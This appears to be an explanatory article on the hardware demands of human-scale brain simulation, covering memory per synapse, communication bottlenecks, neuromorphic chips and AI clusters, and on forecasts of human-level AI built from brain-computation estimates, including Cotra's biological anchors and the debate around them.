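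Lu and colleagues' Digital Twin Brain models the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. That is an average of about 560 synapses per neuron, roughly half the low-end estimate for a real brain. The team used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each 3-millimetre cube of tissue and the chance of connections between cubes. The network ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

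Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. A straight line through the lowest and highest rates suggests that about 49 seconds per simulated second went on work that doesn't depend on spikes, presumably updating the neurons and synchronizing the processors. If so, the network would still run about 50 times slower than real time with each neuron firing only once a second.

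GPUs also speed up simulations of smaller networks. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a companion paper, reports that the GPU program ran about ten times as fast as NEST, the standard simulator, did on ordinary processors. The tests used a few million neurons with about 100 synapses each.

A supercomputer can simulate far fewer neurons when each is modeled in more detail. A 2025 model of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Its neurons are biophysical models, which calculate the electrical currents across the cell membrane. The simulation used 145,728 nodes, or about one for every 62 neurons.

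In CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, more synapses than any of these networks except Izhikevich's. They used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese machine that ranked first among the world's supercomputers in June 2026, and each node handled about 4.7 million neurons. They left out plasticity because they think too little is known to set its parameters across a whole brain. They report arithmetic speed and efficiency on larger machines, but not a slowdown factor.

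### The JUPITER network is a projection

The technical paper on brain simulation with Germany's JUPITER supercomputer supports a weaker claim than the press coverage, which made it sound as if a network the size of the human cortex was ready to run. Futurism wrote that the team had demonstrated that a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections "could be scaled up and run on JUPITER".

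The largest run in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The network had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the synapses in the JUPITER network. Golosio and colleagues say the computing centre's rules prevented larger runs.

For larger sizes, the researchers ran four processes on a single node, and each process built only the share of the network it would hold on a much bigger machine. This test measures how much memory each GPU needs and how long construction takes, but not how fast the full network would run, because no neurons fire. With the setting that used the least memory of the four tested, the network still fitted at the equivalent of 4,096 nodes, more than Leonardo has. The JUPITER figures extend this estimate to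 a machine with newer chips and almost twice as many nodes as Leonardo.

The group had already described a larger run in a conference abstract, *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (Villamar, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The abstract reports using all of Leonardo, which it puts at 12,000 GPUs, to simulate 3.37 billion neurons and 38 trillion synapses. Building the network took about half a second, and its activity was stable. This run is less well documented than the smaller one, because the abstract gives no simulation speed and the later technical paper gives only estimates above 1,024 GPUs.

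Estimates of how close these two simulations came to human size also differ. Villamar and colleagues call 38 trillion synapses about a quarter of the human cortex, while Golosio and colleagues call 35 trillion about a tenth. Zanichelli and colleagues report 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex. By that count, both simulations would have a little over a fifth of the total, and the JUPITER network would have about 60%.

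As of October 2026, the team doesn't appear to have published a full run on JUPITER, so the next table includes that network only as a projection. The memory column gives the total memory of the nodes used, even if the program didn't fill it. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Working memory, terabytes | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
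| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 10^15 | Spiking | 27 processors | — | 4.3 million |
| IBM mouse-scale cortex, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Point | 4,096 processors | 1 | 10 |
| IBM cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | 147,456 processors | 144 | 12,000 |
| Kunkel's network, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes of K | 1,300 | 2,482 |
| Igarashi's cortex, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 63,504 nodes of K | 1,000 | 322 |
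| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes of K | 1,300 | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | — | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | — | — |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | 3.37 billion | 38 trillion | Point | 12,000 GPUs of Leonardo | 770 | — |
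| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | 10,600 | — |
| JUPITER, projected | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | JUPITER | — | Not run |

### How many bytes a synapse takes

Dividing a machine's memory by the number of simulated synapses gives an upper limit on the average memory used per synapse. The true figure is lower because the memory also holds neurons, spikes in transit and the program. The estimate is most useful when the network barely fit in memory.

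CerebroSim's whole-brain network needed at least 4,608 nodes of LineShine, each with 576 gigabytes of memory. Golosio and colleagues ran an existing model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, which fit on as few as 8 GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

| Run | Memory, terabytes | Synapses | Bytes per synapse, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mouse-scale cortex | 1.05 | 50 billion | 21 |
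| IBM cat-scale cortex | 144 | 8.9 trillion | 16 |
| Kunkel's network on K | 1,330 | 11.1 trillion | 120 |
| Igarashi's cortex on K | 1,020 | 24.5 trillion | 41 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 8 GPUs | 0.51 | 24.2 billion | 21 |
| NEST GPU on Leonardo | 770 | 38 trillion | 20 |
| CerebroSim, 4,608 nodes | 2,650 | 100 trillion | 27 |

Apart from the two K computer runs, the results fall between 16 and 27 bytes per synapse. The earlier memory budget came to 8 bytes for a simple fixed synapse and about 13 for one with short-term plasticity and a learning trace, so real programs need perhaps twice as much memory as the bare data. Some of the excess is temporary. Golosio and colleagues found that memory use peaks while the program builds the network and sorts its lists, and the network fits only if there is enough memory for this peak.

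At 20 bytes per synapse, a human brain would need 2,000 terabytes for 10^14 synapses or 20,000 for 10^15. Izhikevich's figure of 10,000 terabytes for 10^15 synapses is equivalent to 10 bytes per synapse.

Regenerating synapses still saves a lot of memory in networks that don't learn. NVIDIA reported that James Knight and Thomas Nowotny fitted the macaque model on a single GPU by generating the connections and weights whenever a neuron fired. CerebroSim can do the same. In Feng and colleagues' test on a network covering 0.78% of the brain, this cut memory use to about 22% of the original and had a negligible effect on running time. Because CerebroSim has this option, its figure of 27 bytes per synapse may be a poor guide to how much memory a stored synapse needs.

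Synapses can be regenerated only if they are fixed and wired by a statistical rule. CerebroSim is therefore strong evidence that a machine can handle the spikes of a human-sized network, but weaker evidence that it could store a particular person's synapses or simulate changes in them.

### What slowed the runs down

Arithmetic speed has rarely limited large brain simulations. The nodes that ran CerebroSim can theoretically perform 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16, or 1.1% of that. LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical speed on the standard test for ranking supercomputers (Maruccia, 2026, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*). That test solves a huge set of equations using dense blocks of numbers, which the hardware handles far more efficiently than spikes. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s,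 under 2% of the machine's speed, even though its neurons need much more calculation than CerebroSim's.

Looking up a neuron's synapses becomes a memory problem only on large machines. The simplest method is for each node to keep a table with an entry for every neuron in the network. At 8 bytes per entry, the table for Kunkel's network would take 15 of the 16 gigabytes on each node of the K computer. Most of the entries would be empty, because each neuron had only about 6,000 synapses and the network was spread over nearly 83,000 nodes. If the wiring is random, a neuron has targets on at most 7% of the nodes, and usually a single synapse on each of those.

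In 2014, Kunkel and colleagues redesigned NEST's data structures for networks spread over so many processes that most neurons have no target in a given process. CerebroSim has the same problem on a larger scale. A table with an entry for each of 86 billion neurons would take 344 gigabytes, even at 4 bytes per entry. Each LineShine node runs 16 processes, and each process would need its own table, but the node has only 576 gigabytes of memory in total. Feng and colleagues therefore store entries only for neurons that have a target in that process. In their test, this cut total memory use to 65% of the original.

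Sending spikes between nodes is also a problem because the messages are many and small. In CerebroSim, a process broadcasts to about 19,000 others on average, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages of this size would use about 4.4% of the available bandwidth if sent separately.

Latency, the delay before even a short message arrives, would also limit them. A single hop between LineShine nodes takes 1.07 microseconds. A process that sent 19,000 messages one after another, waiting for each to arrive, would take 20 milliseconds, 200 times the usual 0.1-millisecond time step. Real machines send many messages at once, but the example shows why faster links alone wouldn't solve the problem.

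CerebroSim uses the delays in the brain's signals to schedule communication between processors. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the program usually doesn't have to deliver it immediately. It bundles spikes that are going the same way, sends the urgent ones first and moves the rest while the processors are busy with other work. Feng and colleagues found that this made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with a standard method, in which every process receives every spike and discards those it doesn't need.

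Adding nodes speeds up a simulation efficiently as long as each processor has enough other work to do while it waits for messages. When Feng and colleagues spread the whole brain over four times as many nodes, from 4,608 to 18,432, the program kept 94% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would give. When they simulated half a brain, that share fell from 93% on 9,216 nodes to 71% on 18,432, because the processors finished their calculations before the messages arrived. Adding nodes therefore works better for enlarging a simulation than for speeding it up.

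Uneven wiring makes all this worse, because processors have to wait for whichever one has the most data to send. In the Digital Twin Brain, the cube of tissue with the most outgoing connections has about 35 times as many as the one with the fewest. Lu and colleagues conclude that memory access, communication and memory size, rather than computation, limit a simulation like theirs.

In 2020, Francesco Cremonesi and colleagues used mathematical models of how simulation programs use hardware to identify memory bandwidth and interconnect latency as the main bottlenecks. Golosio and colleagues also identify communication as a main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. Arithmetic is more of a bottleneck when the simulated neurons are detailed, because each one needs many more calculations for every spike it sends.

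Latency also limits how much faster than real time a simulation can run. Schöfmann and colleagues say modellers would like a hundredfold speed-up to study learning over days of brain time. With 0.1-millisecond steps, each step would then have to finish in one microsecond, which is less time than a single hop takes on LineShine. If every spike in the model took at least several steps to arrive, processors could exchange spikes less often and would have more time for each exchange.

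### The memory wall

Computer designers call the widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the "memory wall." The growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues report differ only moderately over two years, but the gap becomes enormous as they compound.

| Improvement over | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 times | 240 times | 59,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 10 times | 110 times |
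| Links between chips | 1.4 times | 5 times | 29 times |

Designers can put more arithmetic units on a chip with each generation, but data from separate memory has to come in through connections at the chip's edge or surface, and those connections are harder to add.

This trend is bad for event-driven simulations. The simulation in the worked chip budget needs 2.5 FLOP per byte of synapse data, while the example chip can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. At Zanichelli and colleagues' rates, a chip's ratio of FLOP to bytes nearly doubles every two years, so a chip whose ratio matched the simulation's would be about 15 years older than the example chip.

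The Digital Twin Brain would need a machine 65 times faster to run in real time. With the same number of chips and the same program, such a machine would take about eight years to arrive if arithmetic were the limit, 18 years if memory bandwidth were the limit, and 25 years if the links between chips were the limit. Better software can shorten these times considerably, and has done so in the past.

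LineShine is built somewhat differently. Its nodes can perform about 15 FLOP for each byte that their fastest memory delivers. (This figure is for 64-bit numbers and the example chip's is for shorter ones, so the two aren't strictly comparable.) But only 64 of the 576 gigabytes on each node are this fast. The 18,432 nodes in the CerebroSim run have about 1,200 terabytes of fast memory in total, while storing 10^14 synapses at 20 bytes each would take 2,000. Feng and colleagues found that spike delivery sped up most when they put both the synapses and the index in fast memory.

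### Putting memory beside the processor

A more radical solution is to divide the memory into small pieces and put each one next to the core that uses it. Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates some features of nervous systems, do this. Each core stores the state of its own neurons and synapses, and only spikes travel between cores. Reading a synapse takes the same short time wherever it is in the core's memory, so scattered access adds little delay.

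Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine from 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and about 780 to match the number of synapses, even at the low estimate of 10^14. The synapses require more machines because Hala Point has only about 111 for each neuron, a tenth of what that estimate implies for the brain.

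This shortage of synapses is typical because on-chip memory takes up far more area per bit than ordinary working memory, so there is much less of it. BrainScaleS-2, a chip that represents neurons with analogue circuits, provides 256 synapses per neuron circuit and 131,072 in total. The standard model of one square millimetre of cortex has about 3,900 synapses per neuron, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that simulating it would require over 2,000 of these chips.

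Designers also give up flexibility. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth restrict the precision of synaptic weights, the possible delays and how neurons can behave. SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small conventional cores, was built for 1-millisecond steps and for arithmetic without floating-point numbers. When researchers ran the cortex model on it with 0.1-millisecond steps, it ran 20 times slower than real time. A later team reached real time, but only by rearranging the work to suit that model.

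Such limits shaped the network in IBM's own simulation of TrueNorth. The network had 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, or about 250 synapses per neuron. IBM's researchers simulated its 256 million TrueNorth cores on a conventional supercomputer, and the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time.

The record-breaking run by Schöfmann and colleagues used a newer compromise, Graphcore's IPU. This machine-learning chip has memory beside every core but runs ordinary software, so changing the neuron model only means recompiling, which takes seconds. The closest competitor, neuroAIx, uses FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, and often needs a new circuit design for a new model. The table gives Schöfmann and colleagues' figures for the same piece of cortex on various machines. The last column, which isn't theirs, multiplies the energy per synaptic event by 10^14 events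 a second.

| Machine | Speed compared with real time | Nanojoules per synaptic event | Power at human scale, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 | 600 | 60 |
| Two conventional servers, 2022 | 1.9 | 480 | 48 |
| One gaming GPU, 2023 | 3.7 | 74 | 7.4 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards, 2023 | 20 | 48 | 4.8 |
| One FPGA, 2024 | 1.3 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Four IPUs, 2026 | 22.7 | 13 | 1.3 |

SpiNNaker is the only neuromorphic machine in this list and uses the most energy per event. Its chips are also much older than the others, and Schöfmann and colleagues find that, apart from FPGAs, speed has mostly followed improvements in chip manufacturing. Some of the energy figures cover only the processor and others the whole board, so small differences may not reflect the hardware. The human-scale figures are probably too low, because a whole brain would need many more long-distance messages than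 a square millimetre of cortex. At 20 watts for 10^14 events per second, a brain would use 0.0002 nanojoules per event, 65,000 times less than the IPUs.

The IPU result also shows that fast local memory has limited capacity. Four IPUs hold about 300 million synapses, so holding 10^14 synapses would take around 1.3 million IPUs, compared with 5,000 chips in the worked budget. If communication between them were fast enough, those IPUs might run a brain more than 20 times faster than real time, but anyone who wanted only real time would be paying for speed they didn't need.

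### Human-scale needs against an AI cluster

Companies that train language models have built clusters with a lot of fast memory. Colossus, for example, has 100,000 graphics processors. If each has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, like the example chip, the cluster has 8,000 terabytes. The table compares this with the memory requirements worked out earlier and with the requirement at 20 bytes per synapse, which is what real programs need.

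| What has to fit | Terabytes | 80-gigabyte chips | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses at 4 bytes | 400 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 10^14 synapses with short-term plasticity and a learning trace | 1,300 | 16,000 | 16% |
| 10^14 synapses at 20 bytes | 2,000 | 25,000 | 25% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network | 8,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 10^15 synapses at 20 bytes | 20,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 clusters |
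| Sandberg and Bostrom's model with small molecules | 1 million | 12.5 million | 125 clusters |

A cluster of this size could therefore hold a human-sized network of point neurons, with every synapse stored separately, if the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would have 28,800 terabytes of memory, enough for 10^15 synapses. A model of the brain's chemistry would still be far beyond the capacity of either cluster.

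It is less certain whether the cluster could run the network in real time. In theory it has plenty of bandwidth, since 10^14 synapses need the memory bandwidth of about 600 chips at one spike a second and 20 bytes per event. The Digital Twin Brain shows why such estimates may be unreliable. At 7 spikes a second, each of its GPUs handled about 370 million synaptic events per second, or 1.5 gigabytes of useful data per second at 4 bytes per event. The example chip can read over 2,000 times as much.

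If the straight line through Lu and colleagues' results holds, their network needed about 51 seconds to simulate one second with neurons firing once a second. Spread over 100,000 GPUs of the same kind with perfect scaling, it would need about seven seconds. Newer chips would reduce that, but the fall in efficiency from 93% to 71% in the half-brain test on LineShine suggests that scaling would be imperfect. The links in an AI cluster also mainly carry large blocks of numbers between chips, while a brain simulation has to send billions of small messages about spikes.

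## Forecasts built on brain-equivalent hardware

Forecasters have often used estimates of the brain's processing power to predict when AI will match human abilities. They estimate how much hardware could do the brain's work, then extend the trend in computer prices to find when that hardware will become affordable. Grace (2015) lists four inputs to such a forecast: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware the brain's work needs, and how much anyone is likely to pay for it. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI also has to assume that the right software will arrive at about the same time.

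### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1974, Moravec wrote up his first estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^12 operations a second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the figure struck people as horribly pessimistic, because AI researchers had been using computers a million times slower for 20 years. He hoped that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of the new single-chip computers.

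Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the estimate to 10^13 operations per second and predicted both supercomputers of that speed and strong AI by about 2010, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already four times that fast in 2004.

By 1998, Moravec had used his retina calculation to estimate that matching the human brain would take 10^14 instructions a second and 100 terabytes of memory. He expected supercomputers to pass this speed within a decade, but he didn't think anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling roughly every 12 months, and he concluded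 that such machines would appear in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's processing estimate is a hundred times Moravec's. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, he says that 10^16 calculations a second would reproduce the function of every brain region, and that $1,000 would buy this by around 2020. His memory estimate for a general model of the brain is much lower than Moravec's, at 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, according to a blog, The Economic Realms. Uploading a particular person would take perhaps 10^19 calculations a second and 10^18 bits, or 125,000 terabytes.

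The next table gives rough dates when hardware passed each general threshold. The $1,000 column is based on the 2020 price of a V100 processor and on the January 2023 gaming PC that Byrnes used for his estimate. The PC's graphics card alone cost somewhat more than $1,000.

| Threshold | Passed by a supercomputer | Passed by about $1,000 of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 instructions a second | About 2005 | About 2023 |
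| Moravec, 100 terabytes | By 2009 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 10^16 calculations a second | 2011 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 1.25 terabytes | By 2004 | Not yet |

Moravec's date for cheap processing was about right, but Kurzweil's was too early. In 2020 a V100 provided about 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, a thousandth of what he expected. Memory fell further behind Moravec's forecast than processing did. He thought computers would keep about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, because customers would always weigh spending their next dollar on speed against spending it on memory. The 2023 PC had about 40 gigabytes of working memory in total, 2,500 times less than that rule implies.

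Both forecasts covered more than hardware. Computerwoche lists Kurzweil's predictions for later years, including computers able to simulate the entire brain in 2025 and machine intelligence matching human intelligence in 2030. Whether he was right about 2025 depends on what counts as a simulation. The Digital Twin Brain had 86 billion neurons in 2023, but it ran at least 65 times slower than real time, and nobody has shown that it can do what a person does.

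### Biological anchors

A computer fast enough to run a human-level AI may still be far too slow to train one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares this amount with six others suggested by biology.

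Three of these "anchors" start from the brain's processing speed. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She then estimates how much training a network of that size would require:

Training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The middle term, which she calls the horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. A model of this size would have about 3 × 10^14 adjustable parameters. If it needed one data point per parameter, with a horizon of 30 seconds, training would take 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP.

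The medians and weights in the table come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Resembles a brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Up to about 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
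| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the most direct use of a brain estimate. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach peak productivity:

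10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra didn't think this would be enough. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and babies may be born with knowledge that took a long time to evolve. She raised the median by a factor of about a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, and still doubted the result. If it were right, there was a good chance that $30 million to $1 billion would already buy a transformative model, and several companies could have afforded one but hadn't built one.

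Several models have since passed the unadjusted figure. The training estimates below come from Epoch AI's 2022 summary and its later estimates, except Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II.

| Model | Training FLOP | Brain lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
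| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's findings still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Newer models may have used more computing power, but companies publish little about this. Grok 4's training was equivalent to between 5 and 50,000 lifetimes, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used from Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

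Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find xAI's Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though Grok 4 used more computation. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

By late 2026, AI systems can do a good deal of skilled work but can't replace a capable person across a whole job. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a system completes 50% of the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the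 engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

So several hundred brain lifetimes of computation have not produced a machine that can do everything a person can. This doesn't yet refute Cotra's larger figures, which also assume the training methods of 2020. Better methods now get more out of each FLOP. If the gain has been threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime median but nearly a thousand times below the short-horizon median.

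### Why the 2050 date now looks late

Cotra combined the anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and training methods, and got a median date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that her approach held up well but the 2050 date is probably about 20 years too late. Most current estimates of when AI will match people run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

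The largest error was underestimating how fast training methods would improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a transformative model would be slower, so she assumed a halving time of two to three years. But most of the easy improvements in image classification had already been made, and progress on the most advanced models has been much faster.

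Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because the amount of computation grew 3.6-fold and methods became three times as efficient. A ten-billionfold increase takes 18 years at the slower rate and just under 10 at the faster one. When Crox put the new numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

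The brain estimate made much less difference. A tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s changes the lifetime anchor tenfold and the three horizon anchors about a hundredfold, because a larger model in the horizon anchors also needs more data. At the faster growth rate, moving from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range, a factor of 10,000, would therefore delay the lifetime anchor by about four years and the horizon anchors by about eight. Forecasters could have learned more by studying training methods than by refining their estimates of the brain.

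### Do brain figures constrain the date?

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is a mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* consists of invented conversations with Moravec and later forecasters, in which he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. A brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers will be working from a different design.

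Yudkowsky's main analogy is with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computing power would look just as silly to someone who knew how brains and future AI systems compute.

He also expects engineers to need less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second can take at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge amount in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence, and some problems take far fewer operations when the steps are sequential.

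Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a related weakness in Cotra's method. To judge how much less efficient AI was than the brain in 2020, she used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are little help in judging the state of AI in 2020.

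Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors are useful as bounds. On his blog, Cold Takes, he calls the method the best available for estimating when transformative AI will arrive, and he wrote a follow-up for sceptics about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. Cotra's calculation describes one expensive way to build such an AI, by training a very large model with known methods. Once that becomes affordable, someone may well do it if nobody has already found a cheaper way, so the calculation gives a rough latest date. Karnofsky accepts that it offers no reason to change your mind if you expect transformative AI sooner on other grounds.

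Yudkowsky answered that this works as a bound only if the expensive way would succeed. He suspected it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at something like GPT-4. Models in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky, though companies now train them with additional methods and let them work through problems at length before answering. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, but he was right that Cotra's date was too late.

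Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about how to judge the older forecasts. Yudkowsky cites a half-joking law that predictions of strong AI always put it 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts fit this law only loosely. He also thinks it was impressive to predict in 1988 that strong AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, since nobody knew how to build it and most people weren't expecting it at all.

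Karnofsky's argument supports an upper limit on the computing power AI might need better than it supports a lower limit, because an estimate for the brain can't rule out that AI could work with less. The 2023 gaming card was fast enough by Moravec's estimate, but nobody yet knows whether it lacked the speed, the memory or only the right program.

### Counting brains by FLOP/s or by memory

Forecasters also use brain estimates to work out how many human-like minds a given amount of hardware could run. The answer depends heavily on whether they count only FLOP/s or also memory and bandwidth. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a chip with 10^15 FLOP/s and 80 gigabytes of memory matches one brain in FLOP/s. In the worked chip budget, the same chip has enough bandwidth for only 1/120 of a brain and enough memory for 1/5,000. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would therefore match 100,000 brains in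 FLOP/s, but its memory could hold the synapses of only 20.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports Kurzweil's estimate that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second, based on 10 billion people at 10^16 each. He expected the world to produce between 10^26 and 10^29 calculations a second of new computing power each year by the early 2030s. Even at the low end, each year's new chips would match the computing power of all human brains combined.

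If those chips had the same ratio of speed to memory as the example chip, 10^26 calculations a second would take 100 billion of them, with a total of 8 billion terabytes of memory. The table shows how many minds they could run.

| What each mind needs | Minds, by processing | Minds, by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's general model: 10^16 a second, 1.25 terabytes | 10 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Event-driven simulation: 10^15 a second, 400 terabytes | 100 billion | 20 million |
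| Kurzweil's upload: 10^19 a second, 125,000 terabytes | 10 million | 64,000 |

The smaller number in each row is the limit on how many minds the hardware could run. Memory requirements hardly change the number of minds for Kurzweil's general model, but they reduce it by a factor of 5,000 for the simulation and by a factor of more than 150 for uploads.

Counting by FLOP/s may therefore be reasonable for an AI that stores its knowledge compactly and does what a person does. If Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes would be enough, two of these chips could hold one. But counting by FLOP/s badly overestimates how many simulated brains the hardware could run, especially if the brains belong to different people or keep learning.

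Kurzweil's production forecast also looks far too high. A hundred billion of these chips would fill a million clusters of 100,000 chips each, and in 2026 building one such cluster is still a major project for a company.

### When a human brain emulation might arrive

Human-level AI might not work like a brain, so forecasts of when it will arrive are weak evidence of when anyone will emulate a brain. Yudkowsky thinks a new mind could run on less computation than the brain uses, but says uploading a particular person might require simulating neurotransmitters in detail.

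In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would first buy a fast enough supercomputer: 2019 for a network of spiking neurons, 2033 for a model with detailed cell physiology, and 2044 for one that also tracks small molecules. The first date was too early, because they estimated that a spiking network needs 10^18 FLOP/s, and in 2020 $1 million bought about 100 V100s, or 10^16 FLOP/s. The same money would buy 33 of the 80-gigabyte example chips at $30,000 each. Together, those chips would be about 30 times too slow, and their memory would be 3,000 times too small for the 8,000 terabytes Sandberg and Bostrom call for.

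Governments and large companies can spend far more than $1 million, so price isn't the main obstacle to a simple emulation. A large AI cluster could already hold 10^14 synapses, but researchers don't have whole-brain data to load into it. A whole brain is 1.4 million times larger than the largest piece anyone has imaged in enough detail.

Kurzweil says in an article in The Kurzweil Library that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year. If the volume that researchers can map also doubled every year, they would reach a whole human brain in about 20 years, in the late 2040s. Checking the maps would have to speed up as much as taking the images.

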